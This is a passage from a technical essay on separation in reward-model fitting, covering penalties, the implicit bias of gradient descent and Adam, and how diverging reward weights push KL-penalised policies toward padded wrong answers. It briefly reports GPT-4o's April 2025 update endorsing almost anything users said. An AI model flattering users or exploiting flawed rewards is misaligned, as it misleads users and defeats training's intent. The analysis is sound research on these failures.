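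Centring changes nothing for a reward model, which uses only feature differences. The choice of scale matters more as the number of features grows. With 4,096 features that each differ by 0.5, and independent normal priors with standard deviation 2.5 on the weights, a pair's margin has a standard deviation of 2.5 × 0.5 × √4096 = 80. A prior that looks cautious for each weight therefore implies that annotators almost never disagree. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) makes a related point about logistic regression. As the prior on a single coefficient widens, the data it predicts concentrate on two outcomes, so a very wide prior is far from neutral about probabilities.

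### Firth's correction

David Firth's 1993 paper, *Bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates*, aimed to reduce small-sample bias rather than to keep estimates finite. In small samples, maximum likelihood exaggerates the coefficients of a logistic regression, as Rainey and McCaskey (2021) explain in *Estimating logit models with small samples*. One could estimate this bias and subtract it afterwards, but that is impossible when the estimate is infinite. Firth instead changed the equation that defines the estimate.

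The case of one weight shows how. Suppose n pairs all have d = 1, the output with the extra unit wins y of them, and p = σ(w). Maximum likelihood solves y − np = 0. The resulting estimate, log[y/(n − y)], has a bias of approximately

(p − ½) / [np(1 − p)]

because the log odds curve away from zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The left side of the equation falls by np(1 − p) per unit of w, so subtracting p − ½ from it moves the solution by just enough to cancel the bias:

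y − np − (p − ½) = 0, or p = (y + ½)/(n + 1)

This amounts to adding half a win and half a loss. The extra term, ½ − p, is also the derivative of ½ log[np(1 − p)] with respect to w, and np(1 − p) is the Fisher information. With several features the information is a matrix, and Firth's estimate minimises

L(w) − ½ log det I(w), where I(w) = Σ σ(w·dᵢ)(1 − σ(w·dᵢ)) dᵢdᵢᵀ

The correction is equivalent to a prior proportional to the square root of det I(w), which Harold Jeffreys had proposed for other reasons. According to the documentation for an R package from the University of Warwick, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n² with the correction, instead of 1/n.

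In the running example, I(w) is diagonal, so each feature gets its own half win and half loss. Correctness then has 99.5 wins and 0.5 losses, and length has 1.5 wins and 0.5 losses. The estimate is therefore (log 199, log 3), or about (5.29, 1.10), and the model gives the longer of two equally correct answers a 75% chance of being preferred. If all 18 informative pairs in the matched cancer study had gone the same way, the odds ratio would have been 18.5/0.5 = 37 instead of infinity.

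When features overlap across pairs, the correction is less even. It acts as if each pair i came with hᵢ/2 extra wins and hᵢ/2 extra losses, where hᵢ is the pair's leverage, a measure between 0 and 1 of how much the fit depends on it. In the example, each correctness pair has a leverage of 1/99 and the length pair has a leverage of 1. The leverages add up to the number of features, so the correction tempers each pair more when fewer pairs provide evidence for a direction. Label smoothing also mixes in reversed choices, but it treats every pair alike. Since the leverages depend on w, software refits the model repeatedly, updating the extra wins and losses each time.

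In 2002, Heinze and Schemper proposed Firth's method as a solution to separation. It gave finite estimates in their simulations, and they conjectured that it always does. *Bias-reduced and separation-proof conditional logistic regression with small or sparse data sets* (2010) extended the method to matched studies. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018), Kosmidis and Firth proved the conjecture for any data in which no feature difference is redundant.

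To prove that the penalised loss has its minimum at finite weights, let w grow without limit in a direction that converges to u. If u·dᵢ is not zero, the margin of pair i goes to plus or minus infinity, so σ(1 − σ) goes to zero, and the pair's information with it. If u·dᵢ is zero, the pair gives no information about u at any weights. The information about u therefore vanishes, while the information in other directions stays bounded because σ(1 − σ) never exceeds ¼. So the determinant goes to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity. Since L is never negative, the penalised loss goes to infinity. It is finite at w = 0, so its minimum must lie at finite weights.

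Kosmidis and Firth illustrate the result with basketball. Early in the 2014–2015 season, the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. R's standard routine estimated their strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. Taken at face value, these numbers show no significant difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17. Firth's method gave finite strengths and standard errors for every team.

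Unlike ridge and L1, Firth's correction does not depend on the units of the features. Rescaling a feature multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by a constant, which leaves the fitted probabilities unchanged. But the method requires the feature differences between paired responses to span the whole feature space. With 4,096 features and 3,000 pairs, the determinant is zero for any weights, so Firth's penalty is undefined, though ridge still works.

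The correction also pulls predicted probabilities towards one half. The R package by Heinze, Ploner and Jiricka offers two modifications meant to make the probabilities more accurate, but one re-estimates the intercept, which a preference model does not have. Kosmidis and Firth discuss another option, which is to replace the ½ in front of the log-determinant with a smaller number. Estimates remain finite for any positive value. With 0.1, the running example gives (log 991, log 11), or about (6.90, 2.40).

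### What sets the scale

The objection to all these methods is that, under separation, the data set no upper limit on the scale of the weights, so any such limit comes from the penalty. The data do set a lower limit. If the weight on correctness were below 3.48, the chance of 99 agreements in 99 pairs would be under 5%. The corresponding limit for length is −2.94. The ridge estimate for correctness with λ = 1 is 3.35, slightly below its limit, so a penalty can also pull a weight below the range the data support.

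Gelman and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that a prior gives users a false sense of security because it always produces an answer. They reply that users can always run maximum likelihood as well. They also see no reason to ignore what analysts know about plausible effects, such as that an effect of 10 on the log-odds scale would be extraordinary.

One can also test the scale on pairs left out of the fit, usually by fitting the model with several values of λ and keeping the one with the lowest loss on those pairs. This penalises overconfidence, since a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of m has a loss of at least m. The next table gives the expected loss on 100 new pairs with the same mix as before, 99 differing in correctness and one in length, if the true weights are (5, 0).

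| Fit | Correctness | Length | Expected loss on 100 new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, stopped at (8, 8) | 8 | 8 | 9.33 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 7.22 | 3.36 | 6.57 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.2 | 4.66 | 1.18 | 4.88 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 3.35 | 0.40 | 6.34 |
| L1, λ = 1 | 4.58 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Cauchy prior, scale 2.5 | 5.83 | 0.98 | 4.96 |
| Firth | 5.29 | 1.10 | 4.84 |
| True weights | 5 | 0 | 4.67 |

With enough new pairs, the ridge penalty with the highest held-out likelihood would be near 0.2. The L1 fit comes closest to the truth because length is irrelevant here and L1 removes it at this strength.

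Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the existing data, would fail on these 100 pairs. When it holds out the length pair, no remaining pair differs in length, so ridge sets that weight to zero and the loss on the pair is log 2 for every λ. The correct response was preferred in every correctness pair, so a larger weight always improves the held-out likelihood of those pairs. Cross-validation would therefore pick the smallest candidate λ. Held-out likelihood limits the scale of the weights only if the model ranks some held-out pair wrongly.

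Models fitted to separable data often rank new choices wrongly, especially when they have many features. For example, a model that fits thousands of random choices perfectly will still rank about half of any new ones wrongly, so held-out likelihood will be highest under a strong penalty.

Gelman and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on 45 public datasets. On average, a Cauchy prior with scale 0.75 predicted held-out outcomes best. Maximum likelihood did badly, and would have done worse if the software had not stopped after a fixed number of iterations. Firth's correction also did poorly, which they attribute to its not using the knowledge that large effects are rare. The best prior varied by dataset, with a scale of 0.8 for a spam dataset and 2.8 for a chess endgame dataset. They still recommended 2.5 as the default because they preferred to assume less than the evidence would support.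 None of the datasets consisted of preferences between a language model's outputs, so the results are better evidence for using some penalty in a reward model than for choosing any particular scale.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is a weaker guide. If the order of the two outputs is random, a model with zero weights is perfectly calibrated, because it predicts 50% for every pair and the first output wins half the time. An overall check may also miss an error in a rare feature. With λ = 0.01, the model gives the longer of two equally correct answers a 97% chance of winning when the true probability is 50%. Only one pair in 100 is like this, so the error shifts the average prediction by less than half a percentage point, and a developer would have to check those pairs separately. Neither test can directly assess the trade-off between length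 and correctness if no held-out pair differs in both.

### Reporting the uncertainty

A point estimate gives the length feature a single weight, even though one choice provides little information about that weight. The full posterior shows how wide the range of plausible weights is.

| Prior on the length weight | Posterior mode | Posterior mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 (λ = 1) | 0.40 | 0.41 | −1.4 to 2.2 |
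| Normal, standard deviation 10 (λ = 0.01) | 3.36 | 7.9 | −1.0 to 22.4 |
| Jeffreys (Firth) | 1.10 | 2.0 | −1.8 to 7.9 |

The lower ends of the intervals are similar, but the upper ends range from 2.2 to 22.4. This illustrates the objection about scale, because the upper end depends almost entirely on the prior. Comparing the three intervals makes this dependence visible, whereas a reader who sees only the estimate of 3.36 could mistake it for a finding.

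Standard errors computed from the curvature at the mode are a poor substitute for the full posterior. For the wider normal prior, they give an interval from −6.1 to 12.9, because using them assumes a symmetric posterior and the real one has a long right tail. Kosmidis and Firth identify a further problem with Firth's estimate. A finite number of possible datasets gives a finite number of possible estimates, all with finite standard errors, so the usual intervals never include a sufficiently large true weight. With one length comparison, the estimate can only be log 3 or −log 3, and the 95% interval around log 3 ends at 5.6, so neither outcome gives an interval that contains a true weight of 6.

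The posterior mean can also fail to exist. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, prove that under independent Cauchy priors, a weight has no finite posterior mean exactly when its feature alone separates the data, completely or quasi-completely. Both features in the running example do this. As the weight on length grows, the likelihood levels off and the Cauchy density falls only as 1/w², so computing the mean involves integrating roughly 1/w, which diverges even though the mode is finite, at 0.98. For separated data, Ghosh and colleagues recommend priors with lighter tails, such as the normal, which gave more reasonable coefficient sizes in their experiments and predicted about as well.

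## 2004 to 2018: the direction in which the weights diverge

As a penalty on separated data shrinks to zero, the weights again grow without bound, but the ratios between them converge. In *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (2004), Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved a result of this kind for the L1 penalty, and their *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* gives a short proof that also covers ridge. With ridge, the limit is the maximum-margin direction, the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. In the running example, the margin condition requires w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1, so the shortest such vector is (1, 1).

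Two weight vectors of length 1 can both separate the n pairs but have different smallest margins, m and m′, with m > m′. When both vectors are scaled to length R, every pair has a margin of at least Rm under the first, so the loss is at most about n exp(−Rm). Under the second, a single pair contributes about exp(−Rm′). The first vector therefore has the lower loss once R exceeds log(n)/(m − m′). The ridge penalty is the same for both because they have the same length. As λ goes to zero, the best R goes to infinity, so every other direction eventually has a higher penalised loss than the one with the widest margin.

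In the running example, the direction (2, 1) has a lower loss than (1, 1) when the weight vector has norm 10 (0.024 against 0.085), but a higher loss at norm 20 (0.00013 against 0.00007). The number of pairs affects this comparison only through log n, so 99 agreements on correctness can delay this reversal but cannot prevent it. The delay is long, as the ridge weight on correctness is 2.15 times the weight on length at λ = 0.01 and still 1.38 times at λ = 10⁻⁶.

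### Gradient descent without a penalty

Gradient descent reaches the same direction with no penalty at all. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, assume complete separation and a fixed step size small enough for the method to converge, which in the running example means below about 0.08. From any starting point, the weights after t steps are then

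w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. The residual ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. Dividing w(t) by its length makes the residual vanish in the limit, which leaves the direction of ŵ.

When the data are separable, the loss has no minimum at any finite weights, but gradient descent on a smooth loss with a suitable step size still drives the gradient to zero. Every feature difference has a positive component along a separating vector, so the pairs' contributions to the gradient cannot cancel. The gradient can therefore approach zero only if every margin goes to infinity.

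At large margins, the prediction error 1 − σ(m) is close to exp(−m), so a pair with a margin of 10 has about 22,000 times the prediction error of a pair with a margin of 20. If the direction settles while the weights keep growing, the gaps between margins widen, and the pairs with the smallest margins, called support vectors, come to supply nearly all of the gradient. The contribution from earlier training is finite and becomes negligible as the weights grow, so the limiting direction is a sum of the support vectors' feature differences with nonnegative coefficients.

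Only the maximum-margin direction has this form. When the limiting vector ŵ = Σ αᵢdᵢ is scaled so that the support vectors have a margin of exactly 1, its squared length is Σ αᵢ. Any other vector u that gives every pair a margin of at least 1 satisfies u·ŵ = Σ αᵢ u·dᵢ ≥ Σ αᵢ, so u must be at least as long as ŵ.

The logarithm comes from the size of the steps. When the smallest margins are near log t, their prediction errors are near 1/t, so each step adds an amount proportional to 1/t. Their sum up to step t grows as log t, consistent with the assumed size of the margins.

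Soudry and colleagues derive that the loss falls as 1/t, whereas the distance between the direction of w(t) and its limit falls only as about 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps.

How fast the direction converges depends on how quickly the loss flattens at large margins. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the direction has the same limit for a wide family of losses whose slope falls faster than any power of the margin. With fixed steps, exponential tails like the Bradley–Terry loss's give the best rate in this family. Dividing each step by the size of the gradient improves the rate for the exponential loss to log(t)/√t.

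Losses with heavier tails need not lead to the maximum-margin direction. If the slope of the loss in the running example fell as 1/m², the weights would grow as (297t)^(1/3) and (3t)^(1/3), and the weight of correctness would always be 99^(1/3), or about 4.6, times the weight of length. With an exponential tail, a factor of 99 in the gradient only adds a constant to the margin, so the counts do not affect the limiting direction.

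### The path of the running example

When the steps are very small, gradient descent follows a smooth curve called gradient flow, in which t stands for the step size times the number of steps. The two features of the running example never differ in the same pair, so each weight has its own equation. For correctness, dw₁/dt = 99/(1 + exp w₁). Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp w₁ and integrating from zero gives the left-hand equation below, and the same steps for length give the other:

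w₁ + exp(w₁) − 1 = 99t and w₂ + exp(w₂) − 1 = t

The last column of the table is the expected loss on 100 new pairs with the same mix of differences, if the true weights are (5, 0).

| t | Correctness w₁ | Length w₂ | Ratio w₁/w₂ | Training loss | Expected loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.17 | 0.05 | 44 | 11.4 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.44 | 10.3 | 1.53 | 4.77 |
| 10 | 6.89 | 2.18 | 3.2 | 0.21 | 5.86 |
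| 100 | 9.20 | 4.57 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 8.40 |
| 10⁶ | 18.4 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 0.000002 | 19.1 |

The ratio of the length weight to the correctness weight approaches 1 for the same reason as it does when the ridge penalty weakens. For large t, w₁ is close to log t + log 99 and w₂ is close to log t, so ŵ is (1, 1) and the residual tends to (4.6, 0). Only this residual reflects that annotators chose correctness 99 times and length once. More generally, if the support vectors are linearly independent, repeating one of them k times adds log k to its margin and leaves ŵ unchanged.

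Training never gets close to the limit. The two weights would come within 10% of each other only at about t = 9 × 10¹⁹, when the loss would be around 2 × 10⁻²⁰. With single-precision numbers and a step size of 0.01, the updates become so small that rounding erases them at about t = 20,000, when the weights are near (14.5, 9.9). So the theorem gives the direction in which the weights drift, but the final weights depend on how far they have drifted when training stops.

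### Data that are only partly separable

Under quasi-complete separation, the margins diverge in a separable group of pairs, while the remaining pairs have a best fit v̄ at finite weights. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, show that the path of gradient descent then approaches the ray

v̄ + r ū, with r growing from zero to infinity

where ū is the direction that separates the separable group with the widest margin while giving all the remaining pairs a margin of zero. With step sizes that shrink as 1/√t, the squared distance to v̄, measured among the weights that affect the remaining pairs, falls roughly as 1/√t. The direction again converges only at a logarithmic rate.

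In the earlier variation on the running example, one of the 99 choices about correctness was a mistake, so v̄ is (4.58, 0) and ū is (0, 1). The weight on correctness soon settles at 4.58, while the weight on length follows the same equation as before. The weight on length overtakes the weight on correctness at about t = 102 and is three times as large by t = 10⁶. The single mistake changes the limiting direction from (1, 1) to (0, 1), whose correctness component is zero.

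### Adam and weight decay

Developers usually train neural networks with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. When the gradient changes slowly, the result is close to 1 or −1, so every weight moves by about the learning rate at each step, however small its gradient is.

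Soudry and colleagues had found in a small experiment that Adam did not converge to the maximum-margin direction, while adding momentum to gradient descent did not change the direction it converged to. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, showed that if the learning rate shrinks to zero slowly enough, full-batch Adam approaches the largest minimum margin achievable by a weight vector whose largest entry is 1 in absolute value. When the learning rate shrinks as t^(−a), where t is the step number and 0 < a < 1, Adam approaches this margin in polynomial time, much faster than gradient descent approaches its own maximum margin.

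In the running example, full-batch Adam moves the weights on correctness and length about equally from the start, so it skips the stage at which correctness dominates. At a constant learning rate of 0.001, both weights reach about 8 in 8,000 steps. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 needs about 300,000 steps to give length a weight of 8.

Adam is also more sensitive to feature units. If a developer measures length in units ten times smaller, gradient descent still tends toward weights that make one original unit of length worth one unit of correctness. Adam's two weights stay about equal in the new units, so one original unit of length becomes worth ten units of correctness.

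These results leave out the small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. On separated data, the gradients eventually become small compared with any such constant, and Adam then behaves like gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 proof of this but argue that training rarely continues long enough for it to matter, and their simulations with the constant agree with the theory without it.

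Batch size affects the direction more. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) trained on ten random points in 50 dimensions. Full-batch Adam moved in the direction Zhang and colleagues predict, while per-sample Adam, which uses one data point per step, moved in a direction closer to that of gradient descent. They also constructed datasets on which per-sample Adam provably converges to the ordinary maximum-margin direction. All the features of a given point in these datasets have the same absolute value, so Adam's division rescales every feature equally and doesn't affect the direction. On general data, the limit depends on the dataset.

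For the running example, their approximation keeps the two weights at a ratio of √99, or about 10 to 1. The length gradient is nonzero at only one step in 100. If its size at that step is g, its average over the 100 steps is g/100 and its root mean square is g/10, so the length weight moves at a tenth of full speed. The correctness gradient is nonzero at nearly every step, so its weight moves at almost full speed. The theory assumes that no feature difference is exactly zero, but some are zero here, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that changing only the batch size may produce a reward model that values length very differently.

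Weight decay also works differently in Adam. In plain gradient descent it is the same as the ridge penalty, and the path ends at the ridge estimate. AdamW, a widely used variant, subtracts a fraction ηλ of each weight at every step, separately from the gradient update, where η is the learning rate. The gradient update stays about η in size however small the gradient becomes, so a weight keeps growing until it reaches about 1/λ. With λ = 0.01 and full batches, both weights in the running example therefore approach 100, whereas the ridge estimate for the same λ was (7.22, 3.36). They need on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to get close, which is ten million at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so training may end long before weight decay has any influence. The limit of about 1/λ is consistent with a result by Xie and Li (2024), summarised by Zhang and colleagues, that if AdamW converges, its limit satisfies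 the conditions for an optimum under a cap on the size of every weight.

### Whether the divergence does harm

Arguably, the divergence does not matter, because a reward model with very large weights ranks answers exactly as one with smaller weights in the same direction would. There is also theoretical support for wide margins, as Rosset and colleagues cite bounds on the error rate for new data that improve as the margin grows. Such bounds exist both for support vector machines, which explicitly look for the maximum-margin direction, and for boosting, which builds a predictor from many simple ones.

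Experiments with neural networks give the argument some support. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, for 4,000 passes over the data. Between the 50th pass and the last, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the size of the final layer's weights doubled. The share of validation images the network misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They attribute this rise to the growing weights, which make each misclassified image add more to the loss even as the number of such images falls. They conclude that a rising validation loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and advise developers to watch the error rate instead.

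That advice suits a classifier, whose user needs only the predicted class. For a reward model, the size of the gap is part of the output. At t = 10⁶, the model in the running example gives the longer of two equally correct answers a 99.9999% chance of being preferred when the true chance is 50%, and this error raises the validation loss.

The appeal to rankings fails because the weights change direction as well as scale. In the earlier example, one answer is correct and the other is one unit less correct but three units longer. At t = 1, the model gives the correct answer a 96% chance of being preferred. The two rewards are equal at about t = 12, and at t = 100 the model gives the longer answer a 99% chance. The model ranks all 100 training pairs correctly at each of these times, and its training loss falls throughout.

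The bounds for wide margins don't rule this out, because they concern new pairs from the same source as the training pairs. On such pairs, the weights (1, 1) make no more mistakes than the true weights do, since both rank correctness pairs by correctness and no weights can predict the random choices on length pairs. The weights (1, 1) do harm only on pairs that trade length against correctness, and the training data contain none. The maximum-margin criterion depends only on the smallest margin, so one random choice counts as much as 99 reliable ones, and here the criterion favours the wrong weights. The true direction (1, 0) has a smallest margin of zero, because it scores both responses in the length pair equally, while (1, 1), scaled to unit norm, has a smallest margin of 0.71.

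Rosset and colleagues call it an open question whether maximum-margin models predict well or whether a penalised model should always be expected to do better. Statistical intuition and some boosting experiments favour the penalised model, but Rosset and colleagues also report many cases, including some of their own, in which maximising the margin gave reasonable predictions. Hastie (2006) states more definitely, in *Regularization Paths*, that the end of the path is not always of interest and that a point along it is often better.

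### Early stopping as a choice of point on the path

Early stopping means ending training before the loss has converged. On separated data, this describes any training run that ends, and the number of steps then acts as a penalty. Ji and Telgarsky make this precise for gradient descent by comparing w(t) with the weights that have the lowest loss among all vectors whose length is at most that of w(t). Both approach the same ray, with the same guaranteed rates. Rosset and colleagues show a similar result for boosting, which approximately minimises the loss under a limit on the sum of the absolute weights, with the limit rising at each iteration.

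Gradient descent and ridge follow different paths to the same limit. At t = 1 in the running example, gradient descent gives the weights (4.56, 0.44). The ridge estimate with the same norm is (4.46, 1.03), which puts more than twice as much weight on the length feature. Early stopping does better here because gradient descent learns the frequent feature first, and ridge has no such order. The next table gives the point on each path with the lowest expected loss on 100 new pairs. The true weights have an expected loss of 4.67.

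| Path | Ratio of correctness to length | Best stopping point | Expected loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting with very small steps | infinite at first, then falls towards 1 | (5, 0) | 4.67 |
| Adam, batch size one (approximation) | about 10 throughout | (4.98, 0.50) | 4.70 |
| Gradient flow | 99 at first, then falls towards 1 | (4.90, 0.59) | 4.72 |
| Adam, full batch (equal steps) | 1 throughout | (4.44, 4.44) | 6.33 |

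Boosting changes only the weight with the steepest gradient, so it leaves the weight on length at zero until the weight on correctness reaches log 197, or about 5.28. Before that, it passes exactly through the true weights, because length is irrelevant in this example. Full-batch Adam has no good stopping point, since its path never comes near the true direction.

The gradient-flow optimum is at t = 1.4. With plain stochastic gradient descent, t is roughly the learning rate times the number of passes over the data, divided by the batch size. Reward models are usually trained for a single pass, which corresponds to t = 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of one. In that pass, the length pair produces one update, which raises the length weight by 0.05. Fourteen passes would reach the optimum, and 1,000 passes would take the weights to (9.20, 4.57).

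Early stopping, like ridge, depends on the units of the features. If length is measured in units ten times smaller, the gradient for its weight is ten times larger, and each change in that weight changes the margin ten times as much. The length pair then gains margin as fast as 100 identical pairs would in the original units. By t = 1 its margin is 4.57, slightly above that of the correctness pairs, so correctness does not dominate at any stopping time.

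A developer who doesn't know the true weights has to choose the stopping time from data. In *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*, Hastie, Rosset and colleagues (2004) addressed the same problem for the penalty of a support vector machine. They observed that users commonly accepted a default that often gave the least restrictive model, argued that the choice can be critical, and computed the fits for all values of the penalty with about as much computation as a single fit. Gradient descent already produces a path of weights as it runs, so a developer can save the weights at intervals and compare them on held-out pairs.

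In the running example, accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind is useless for this because it is the same at every t above zero. The validation loss is more informative. Soudry and colleagues prove that it eventually rises in proportion to log t if the maximum-margin direction ranks any held-out choice wrongly. With 100 new pairs of the same mix, the chance of at least one such choice is about 74%. Otherwise, all the new choices agree with (1, 1), and the validation loss falls for as long as training continues.

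## 2022: what diverging rewards do to the optimised policy

A policy trained on the reward model's scores responds to the size of each reward gap as well as its sign. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. For each prompt x, the policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β E[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

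with y drawn from π in both terms. The second expectation is the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, calls this penalty the main lever against overoptimisation in practice.

### The KL-penalised optimum

The best policy has a closed form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in a few lines. Writing r as β log exp(r/β) turns the objective into

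β E[log(π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/π(y | x))]

The numerator becomes a probability distribution after division by its sum over all outputs, Z(x). Call that distribution π*. The objective is then

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no influence on the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

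For any two outputs to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(y | x)/π*(y′ | x) = [π_ref(y | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)] × exp([r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]/β)

A reward gap equal to β therefore multiplies the reference odds by 2.7, and a gap of 10β multiplies them by 22,000.

The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat the formula as an idealisation that standard algorithms such as PPO approximate near convergence. An output with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, so KL-penalised training only reweights outputs that the reference policy can already produce, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out. That paper's analysis also assumes that the fitted reward stays between −B and B on those outputs,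 so training can multiply an output's probability by at most exp(2B/β). On separated data, no fixed B holds throughout reward-model training.

### Scale and direction

Multiplying every reward by c turns r/β into cr/β, which has the same effect as dividing β by c. On separated data, the weights keep growing as the reward model trains, so a fixed β gives a weaker and weaker penalty.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how much the scale of the rewards alone can change the optimal policy. A generator produces three outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A faulty reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, which puts the worst output 0.02 above the best. With β = 1, this mistake is harmless, because the optimal policy produces the worst output only 2.2% of the time. If all three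 rewards were 160 times larger, the worst output would be as likely as the best, and if they were 1,000 times larger, it would be about 20 million times as likely.

Developers can also change the effective scale by accident when they periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. For an exact optimiser, each round of training multiplies the policy by exp(r/β) once more, so k rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by k. In practice, resets can also help. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resets led training to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate.

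The optimal policy also depends on the direction of the weights. In the running example, suppose the reference policy gives two answers to a new prompt. One is short and correct, with φ = (1, 0) and a probability of 99%. The other is wrong and heavily padded, with φ = (0, 6) and a probability of 1%. The table shows the optimal policy's probability for the padded answer under the ridge weights and at three times t on the gradient-flow path.

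| Reward weights | Reward of correct answer | Reward of padded answer | Padded answer at β = 1 | Padded answer at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 3.35 | 2.41 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| t = 1 | 4.56 | 2.66 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| t = 10 | 6.89 | 13.06 | 83% | 1.8% |
| t = 100 | 9.20 | 27.41 | 99.9999% | 5.9% |

At t = 100 and β = 1, the odds in favour of the padded answer are about 800,000 to 1.

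Raising β moves every row closer to the reference value of 1%, but never past it. At every β, the padded answer is less likely than under the reference policy with the first two sets of weights, and more likely with the last two. It becomes more likely at about t = 2.4, when the weight on correctness falls below six times the weight on length. The stopping time with the lowest expected loss on new pairs was t = 1.4, so stopping then would have avoided the problem here, but not if the padded answer had been somewhat longer.

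Dividing the t = 100 weights by 3.04 makes them as long as the ridge weights, which separates the effect of length from that of direction. The odds for the padded answer fall from 800,000:1 to about 4:1. The policy still gives the wrong answer 80% of the time, compared with 0.4% with the ridge weights, and this remaining difference is due to direction alone.

A larger β can compensate for the scale of the rewards, but it has to keep rising as the rewards grow. To keep the correct answer more likely than the padded one, β must be above 4.0 at t = 100 and above 14 at t = 10⁶. Developers tune β by experiment. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that well-tuned KL-penalised training kept policies close to the reference model but was sensitive to the coefficient. Ackermann and colleagues report that some recent projects drop the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Without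 the penalty, an exact optimiser puts all its probability on the highest-reward output. The scale of the rewards then no longer matters, but if the wrong output has the highest reward, the policy always produces it.

The equivalence between c and β also fails if the learned reward is only one part of the total, because multiplying one part of a sum by c changes the direction of the total reward. Suppose a developer subtracts a fixed 3 points per unit of length. This penalty outweighs the learned weight on length at t = 10, which is 2.18, but not at t = 100, when the weight is 4.57. The padded answer then beats the correct one by 9.41 to 9.20, despite the penalty.

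An imbalance between rewards made GPT-4o endorse almost anything its users told it after an OpenAI update in April 2025. Lambert recounts that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the primary rewards. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. Lambert does not attribute the imbalance to separation, and it could have had many other causes.

### Best-of-n sampling and normalised rewards

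Best-of-n sampling removes the scale effect. It draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the language model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that adding a constant to the true reward cannot make best-of-n worse, because the answers stay in the same order. Multiplying by a positive constant also preserves the order.

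If no two answers tie, one can calculate how far best-of-n moves the policy without knowing the rewards at all. Let u be the share of reference answers that score no higher than the selected one. The largest of n uniform draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of the new policy's density to the reference policy's. The KL divergence is the mean of the logarithm of this ratio:

KL = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

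since E[log u] = −1/n. The chance that the selected answer has a higher reward than a fresh reference answer is n/(n + 1), as *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows. The fresh answer is one of n + 1 exchangeable draws, and it comes first with probability 1/(n + 1).

In the example with two answers, if the reward model ranks the padded answer first, best-of-16 returns it whenever it appears among the 16 draws. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, whether t is 10, 100 or 10⁶. At n = 100 it is 63%. With the ridge weights, best-of-n returns the padded answer only if all n draws are padded. Best-of-n is therefore affected by the change in the weights' direction but not by their growth.

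Normalising the rewards has a similar effect. A developer can subtract the mean reward of the reference policy's answers and divide by the standard deviation of those rewards, which cancels any factor c. In the two-answer example, the normalised gap is 10.05 at every t above 2.4, so the odds in favour of the padded answer at β = 1 stay at 234 to 1. The odds remain high because the reference policy gives the padded answer a probability of only 1%, so that answer adds little to the standard deviation and its normalised reward is far from the mean. GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, automatically divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers to the same prompt. Ackermann and colleagues use a variant without the normalisation, which keeps the scale of the rewards.

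### The curve of true reward against KL

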